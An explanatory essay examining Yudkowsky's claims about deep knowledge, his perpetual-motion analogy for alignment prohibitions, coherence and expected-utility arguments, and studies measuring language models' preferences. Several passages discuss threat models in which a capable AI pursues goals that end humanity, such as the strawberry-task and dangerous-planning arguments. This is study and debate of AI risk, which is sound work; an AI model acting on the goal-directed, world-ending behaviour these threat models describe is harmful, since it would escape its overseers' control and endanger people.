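A reader of Shimi's essay on Carnot suggested a simpler explanation. Perhaps a thousand people tried ideas that each had about one chance in a thousand, and Carnot's happened to work despite resting on a bad analogy. If so, Shimi could learn as much from any of the others, and probably more from people who were wrong in plausible ways. Shimi replied that an unguided guess would have had a chance of around 10⁻⁶⁰, so something must have steered Carnot towards the truth. The reader agreed that scientists start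 with ideas far better than random ones, but doubted that Carnot's were any better than his contemporaries'.

They were arguing about different parts of the evidence. If there are a million hypotheses, raising one of them to a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits of evidence, and raising it to 10% takes 6.8 more. Everyone in the reader's imaginary crowd has the first 10 bits. We would expect one success among a thousand such people by chance, so a single success gives little reason to think that the winner had the other 6.8. Another participant asked why people who had enough evidence to reach one in a thousand would have no more than that. The reader answered that in general they might have more, and that the figure was only a guess based on how many ideas people had probably tried in this case.

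Yudkowsky himself had warned about this kind of selection. People remember the scientist who reached the answer first on the least evidence, and Yudkowsky told his readers never to forget the famous cases in which armchair reasoning failed. He still thought chance could not explain Einstein's several successes in a row. Norton's reconstruction of Einstein's route to special relativity, the earlier theory of space and time, gives that view some support. Norton finds that years of exploration had left the theory's strange new idea about simultaneity as the only viable option.

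Most new theoretical ideas turn out to be mathematically inconsistent, the physicist Matt Strassler writes, and non-experts rarely hear of them because the failures don't usually reach the press or books. Einstein himself later spent decades searching for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, relying even more on mathematical principles than before, but never found one. A commenter on *Einstein's Speed* asked what percentage of the scientists who tried Einstein's method had been right, and nobody there had a figure. Without that figure, the successes of Einstein and Carnot don't help much in deciding how far to trust the next person who claims to have such constraints.

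### The homework and the three-part check

One reader of Shimi's essay on deep knowledge thought Yudkowsky was in effect saying "Trust me" when he talked about homework he couldn't specify. If Einstein had announced the conclusions of special relativity that way, the reader argued, his listeners would have had only limited reason to believe him. Scientists publish their homework so that other people can look for flaws in it.

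The mathematician David Hilbert's example suggests that a reader can acquire deep knowledge. Einstein lectured on his 1913 theory in Göttingen for about a week in the summer of 1915, with Hilbert as his host. By November Hilbert was so close behind that, according to Janssen and Renn, Einstein may have rushed his new equations into print. Hilbert was an exceptional student, but he made this progress from lectures and published papers, even though the theory in them was wrong.

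Shimi had felt the same frustration, which was his main reason for writing the essay. He replied that Yudkowsky had been explaining these ideas for 13 years, so Yudkowsky wasn't hiding the work behind them, and that principles this basic are hard to state. But he disagrees with Yudkowsky about how to teach them. Yudkowsky mostly gives many examples and lets people find the pattern, whereas Shimi would first say what the principle is and what it is good for.

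Shimi also proposed a check that doesn't require trusting Yudkowsky. An outsider would first work out which successful hypotheses the principle is supposed to compress, then see whether people can rederive them from it and whether it rules out a decent part of the hypothesis space on other problems. He admitted that this would be a lot of work, but he thought that declining to spend the time was different from saying that nobody could check.

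The check on expected utility theory would have to begin with a list of the theory's successes, which could include the examples Yudkowsky gave Ngo, such as the Apollo programme. Someone with no stake in the theory should draw up the list and include awkward cases. One is the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people pick a combination that no assignment of utilities to the prizes can explain.

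The rederivation would need a rule for deciding which outcomes count as different, and Yudkowsky did not give Ngo one. The testers would write down every other assumption they used. They would also have to set up the derivation so that it could fail, as the calculation for Mercury did in 1913. The theory should also account for the list better than everyday psychology does.

For the last part, the testers would choose a problem that played no role in developing the theory and list the answers that informed people consider possible. Before anyone looks at the data, they would record which answers the theory excludes. Excluding seven eighths of a set of equally likely answers would provide about three bits of information, if the right answer was among those left. Wentworth's forecast about bacteria comes closest to this test.

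Nobody appears to have carried out the whole check. Shimi proposed it in a comment under his essay but did not attempt it there. The money-pump arguments don't replace it, because they give an agent reasons to satisfy the axioms, while Shimi's check would involve working out how much of what people already know about real agents follows from the theory.

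## What does the thermodynamics analogy claim, and does it carry over to AI?

Shimi thinks deep knowledge is mainly useful for prohibitions, which are claims that something can't happen or can't work. He noticed that Yudkowsky rarely makes forecasts, even loose ones, but constantly points out plans that would fail. *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* explains this with the example of perpetual motion. If an inventor announces a perpetual motion machine but doesn't mention thermodynamics, any scientifically literate person will doubt it without studying the drawings. An inventor who gave a plausible way around the laws of thermodynamics would deserve more attention. Shimi thinks alignment proposals should be judged the same way, so one that ignores the obstacle Yudkowsky has in mind deserves little credence.

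### What a strong prohibition looks like

Carnot's limit on heat engines is a good example. A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something cold. The share that becomes work can't exceed 1 − Tc/Th, where Th and Tc are the temperatures of the hot and cold bodies in kelvins, measured from absolute zero. For an engine working between 600 K and 300 K, the limit is 1 − 300/600, or 50%.

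The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy never falls. A body that gives up heat at a steady temperature loses entropy equal to the heat divided by the temperature. The hot body, at 600 K, therefore loses 600 ÷ 600 = 1 joule per kelvin when it gives up 600 joules. The cold body has to gain at least that much entropy, which takes 300 joules of heat at 300 K, so at most 300 joules are left for work. If the two bodies have the same temperature, the limit is zero.

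An engineer cannot use this limit to predict the efficiency of a particular engine, which might be 35% or 5%. But the limit applies to every design, so a critic can know that a claim of 60% between those temperatures is wrong before finding the mistake behind it. Anyone who built an engine with 60% efficiency and measured the heat and the work could refute the law.

The surer people are of a prohibition, the less credence they should give a proposal that violates it. When a plan can work only if the prohibition is false, its chance of working can't exceed the chance that the prohibition is false. Someone who is 99.9999% sure of the second law gives a perpetual motion machine at most a one-in-a-million chance of working. But if they were only 80% sure of a prohibition in alignment, they could still give a plan that violates it a 20% chance, and might sensibly fund it.

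### The comparison with scripture

Shimi's essay describes rereading an old essay by Yudkowsky about asking what to anticipate, which Shimi had once taken to be about making predictions and now thought was about ruling things out. This gave one reader "an icky feeling" because it reminded them of the Bible, whose wording is loose enough for believers to reinterpret a verse whenever new evidence comes in. Shimi replied that a prohibition isn't loose in that way, because anyone who does the forbidden thing refutes it.

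The reader then explained that they were complaining about a pattern in which people spend years working out what an author meant before the author eventually tells them. Shimi agreed that the parallels with biblical analysis were enormous and attributed them to Yudkowsky's literary style. Shimi's first reply works for perpetual motion because everyone agrees on what would count as a perpetual motion machine. It helps Yudkowsky only where he has said equally clearly what nobody will be able to do.

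### What Yudkowsky said about thermodynamics

Shimi relies on a passage from the September 2021 dialogue in which Yudkowsky told Ngo that if this were a matter of thermodynamics, he would just say, "Oh, that's a perpetual motion machine. You can't build one of those. Sorry." Yudkowsky was explaining why he does not talk about AI with the certainty that the comparison suggests. He had just said that he is very confident when he has a detailed formal theory with detailed, correct advance predictions. Otherwise, he says that something looks likely and stays alert for a "miracle", his word for a helpful surprise. A few minutes later, he said that he adds a disclaimer about the future being hard to predict, and that he would drop it if he were talking about thermodynamics or the masses of particles.

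Shimi's account of the form of Yudkowsky's claims is better supported. Earlier that day Yudkowsky had told Ngo, "There is something forbidden in my model that is not forbidden in yours." But in November 2021 he objected that a draft summary by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah put his view too strongly. The draft said that people should expect catastrophe unless they find a way to constrain an AI's goals. Yudkowsky answered that he doesn't go around "randomly slicing away huge sections of the solution space", and suggested saying that people should expect catastrophe by default. He was blunter about using AI to do alignment research, saying that asking for a system weak enough to be safe and strong enough to save the world is nearly always like asking for water that isn't wet.

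Yudkowsky returned to perpetual motion in 2025, while discussing how to get good suggestions from an AI when people can't verify them. He wrote that when a long paper doesn't state the key problem and its solution up front, he guesses that its author is like an inventor whose machine has become too complicated for them to track how the conservation laws apply. A commenter objected that thermodynamics has far more evidence behind it than any argument against an alignment plan. Yudkowsky replied that he was asking what the plan for getting such suggestions was, not saying that thermodynamics ruled them out.

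Astral Codex Ten's *Practically a Book Review* describes Yudkowsky's use of the comparison similarly. Inventors who hear only shallow criticism tend to respond by tweaking their designs, so debunking one machine doesn't end the argument. On this narrower reading, he is asking people to say how their plans deal with the central difficulty. That request is reasonable and needs much less evidence than a ban, but it also achieves less, since a plan without an answer may only be unfinished. Someone else in the 2025 exchange had compared alignment plans to plans for a nuclear reactor, which is difficult to build but possible.

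### Does the theory apply?

In the comments under the 2021 dialogue, readers discussed what could count as evidence against a theory as basic as thermodynamics. Vaniver wrote that an engine that appeared to beat Carnot's limit would make them suspect a hidden source of energy before they doubted the theory, but that enough such engines, or a better theory, would change their mind. Another reader pointed out that the limit covers only heat engines. A fuel cell, for instance, turns chemical energy directly into electricity, so it would be a mistake to dismiss one for exceeding Carnot's limit.

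Shimi was worried about people applying a true theory to a problem it doesn't fit. He explained that addition could be the wrong tool for a problem without being false, such as when the order of the operations changes the result. Evolution could likewise be a true theory and still be a poor guide to AI, given how people build AI. He thought that anyone who applies a theory to a new domain should explain why they think it fits.

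Another commenter, dxu, thought thermodynamics was more than a useful abstraction because it follows from more basic physics. Energy conservation follows from Noether's theorem, and the second law follows from the universe having started with very low entropy and having no matching condition at its end. dxu argued that people who understand this can no longer coherently imagine a universe like ours without these laws. A critic of the laws would have to find a flaw in the derivation or show that physics lacks the properties the derivation assumes. dxu thought Yudkowsky's critics should likewise name an important difference between evolution and AI and show that it undermines a particular conclusion.

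Ngo objected that this put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Anyone who accepted Yudkowsky's theory on those terms would also have to accept deep theories linking AGI with capitalism, symbolic logic or cultural evolution. A fourth commenter thought counterexamples would quickly expose such theories, since it would be hard to describe an AI that killed everyone as the next stage of capitalism. Ngo replied that a believer could call it the latest evidence of capitalism's growing destructiveness, or say with Marx that capitalism contains the seeds of its own destruction. The commenter answered only "You know it when you see it," but Ngo was asking what outsiders who can't see it should believe.

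The perpetual motion comparison has since become an example of Ngo's problem. *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025) raises the possibility that the billions Mark Zuckerberg is investing in superintelligence are the modern equivalent of arguing for perpetual motion, and tries to find a law based on entropy that would show why. Yudkowsky uses the comparison against plans for making superintelligence safe, while this essay uses it against superintelligence itself. Someone who hears only the comparison has no way to choose between these two uses. They would need a derivation from premises they can check, as dxu described for thermodynamics.

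### What Yudkowsky's view forbids and permits

In their dialogue, Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on what his model ruled out, and Yudkowsky's answers varied a good deal in strength.

| Possible development | Yudkowsky's answer in 2021 |
|---|---|
| An AI produces two strawberries identical down to their cells, and the world survives | He doesn't think this can be done |
| AI reaches a certain level and stays there for ten years, while wide adoption changes the trend in GDP | His model "mainly rules out" this |
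| The US and China cooperate deeply on AI before it causes any disaster | He is sceptical, because politics has never gone that well |
| People spend five years using systems that can dramatically increase world GDP | He would be very pleasantly surprised, but no single principle prohibits it |
| AI passes slowly through a half-capable stage, between matching patterns and dangerous planning | Allowed |
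| Another surprising revolution arrives before AGI | Entirely reasonable to suspect |

Yudkowsky's prediction about the strawberry task is the closest of these to a ban on perpetual motion. To do the task, an AI would have to build microscopic machinery or organisms, which he compared to inventing a whole engineering discipline without being able to run cheap, detailed simulations. He expects that the first system able to do this will also be able to end the world, and that any safer method will come too late. Anyone who did it safely would refute him. No AI has yet done it at all, which is what nearly everybody would have predicted in 2021, so the ban has not had the kind of real test that Carnot's limit faces whenever somebody builds a better engine.

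The half-capable stage matters more to the dispute. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI and the moderator, suggested that much of Ngo's hope lay there. At that stage, people might learn how to align AI in practice, and perhaps even use that AI to save the world, before anyone built more dangerous systems. Soares had thought Yudkowsky was confident that this wouldn't happen slowly. Yudkowsky answered that it was allowed, and that he would have no grounds to complain if it did. So his prohibition doesn't cover the route Ngo wanted to take.

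Two of Yudkowsky's looser forecasts had mixed results. He said he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised, but in November 2021 he called this incautious and suggested replacing "expect" with something like "would very tentatively guess". Self-driving cars came first, and by 2025 Waymo was running commercial driverless taxis in several US cities. He also said he would not be surprised if online anime companions held impressively humanlike conversations, because nobody would need a regulator's approval to release them. Elon Musk's xAI released one called Ani in July 2025. Neither forecast tests his theory of intelligence, since both depended mostly on what regulators would allow.

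Deep learning overtook Yudkowsky's old argument about self-improvement. He compared his mistake to worrying about how an app will serve a million users when the company will fail because it can't hire enough programmers to build it. He said he had claimed only that self-improvement would take AI much further once it was already very capable, and that he still believed this.

Ngo thought the same thing could happen again. Yudkowsky's argument about dangerous planning implies human extinction only if nothing else happens first that makes the argument much less relevant. Yudkowsky answered that his allowance for miracles already covered this, though he put the chance of a miracle saving humanity below 10%. Carnot needed no such allowance because his proof covers heat engines of every design. An argument about one route to powerful AI can be sound without helping anyone foresee the others.

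### Must a capable AI maximise expected utility?

The theorem behind expected utility theory is as secure as Carnot's limit, but it applies only to agents whose preferences satisfy its axioms. Wentworth's forecast about bacteria is one way to test whether real agents meet that condition. He extended the forecast to resources that an organism stores, such as fat. Their value should be a weighted sum of what they would be worth in each environment the organism might encounter, with consistent weights that act as probabilities. He expected exceptions in cells' signalling networks, where cells burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly. To cover those, he would have to give information a value too. If he added that value only after finding waste, he could explain away almost any result. If the forecast succeeded, it would show that natural selection can produce coherent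 behaviour in something as harmless as a bacterium, which would mean that coherence alone doesn't make an agent dangerous.

In his 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the claim that capable agents must satisfy the axioms. He focuses on completeness, the axiom that an agent always either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. Suppose someone can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If the dollar makes no difference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent their preferences.

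Such a person seems easy to exploit. They might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley answers that they can avoid this by following a policy of never choosing anything strictly worse than an option they have already turned down. The person who gave up the egg and the dollar would then refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley proves that this policy never requires agents to act against their preferences, as long as their strict preferences are transitive, they know which offers are coming and they can reason backwards from the last one.

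Yudkowsky replied that when the agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction completed the cycle, since the agent would have no reason to object. Thornley answered that his policy gives the agent a reason to object. Yudkowsky then brought up a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences, and asked for a concrete example of something powerful that escapes exploitation without maximising expected utility. Another reader proposed an agent that follows Thornley's policy and prefers one basket of fruit to another only if the first has at least as many apples and at least as many bananas, and asked what advantage an expected utility maximiser would have over it.

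Thornley accepted that the most powerful agents people could build may well be close to expected utility maximisers, but he denied that money-pump arguments make it likely that an agent which starts out different will become one. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had already defended the weaker claim that coherence pushes agents towards pursuing goals consistently. Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, later offered a theorem for a simplified world where each state and action fully determine the next state, and where the values concern the state at some final time. That answers the complaint that no such theorem exists, but it doesn't show that a trained AI will have values of that kind. Thornley's policy seems enough to defeat a strict prohibition, because it shows how an agent could avoid exploitation without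 maximising expected utility, but experiments are needed to find out what training actually produces.

### Measuring the preferences of language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested something close to the first half of Yudkowsky's forecast that training would lead a capable AI to weigh outcomes by their value and likelihood. The researchers showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which outcome each model preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

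They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Three pairwise choices have eight possible outcomes, two of them cycles, so a model answering at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. The researchers also gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and modelled the chance of choosing x over y as Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)), where Φ converts a score into a probability using the bell curve. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the chance is Φ(1.41), or about 92%. This formula fitted the choices of larger language models better.

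The result supports Yudkowsky's view, since the rankings emerged without anyone programming them in. But a consistent ranking needs only completeness and transitivity, whereas expected utility theory also covers gambles. The experiment also can't answer Thornley's question about completeness, because a model that has to answer "A" or "B" will choose one whether it is indifferent or has a preferential gap. Telling the two apart would require improving one option slightly, as with the dollar. Averaging over both orders also makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent.

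The evidence about gambles is less favourable. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) sets out a test of language models on all four axioms, including those about lotteries. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that researchers who tested the same axioms found widespread violations, but that models did substantially better when they reasoned for longer before answering. The improvement fits Yudkowsky's expectation that more capable systems will be more coherent, but a tendency with widespread exceptions is much weaker than a law of thermodynamics.

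It is also unclear how to interpret the measured preferences. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell showing that models' scores for cultural values change considerably with the wording and format of the questions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that some inconsistency is compatible with rational choice, so researchers need a standard for how often a model must favour an option before they say the model prefers it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends using such tests to diagnose a trained system, but warns against treating them as evidence of a stable utility function.

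Even a stable ranking may have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings for seven newer models in four domains, including animals and public policy. On choices held back from the fitting, the rankings predicted the models' answers with 94.4% accuracy on average, and never below 88.9%. But when the study used these rankings in behavioural experiments, it found a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. This is a serious problem for using the 2025 results to support Yudkowsky's forecast, because he was predicting how AIs would behave when allocating limited resources between conflicting plans.

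If later models close that gap and satisfy every axiom, Yudkowsky's forecast will have been correct, but that won't make alignment impossible. *Revealed Rationality* notes that a model could satisfy all the axioms and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function. It could also have good ones, because the axioms rule out inconsistent choices but don't specify goals. To argue that alignment is difficult, Yudkowsky also needs evidence about which goals training tends to produce.
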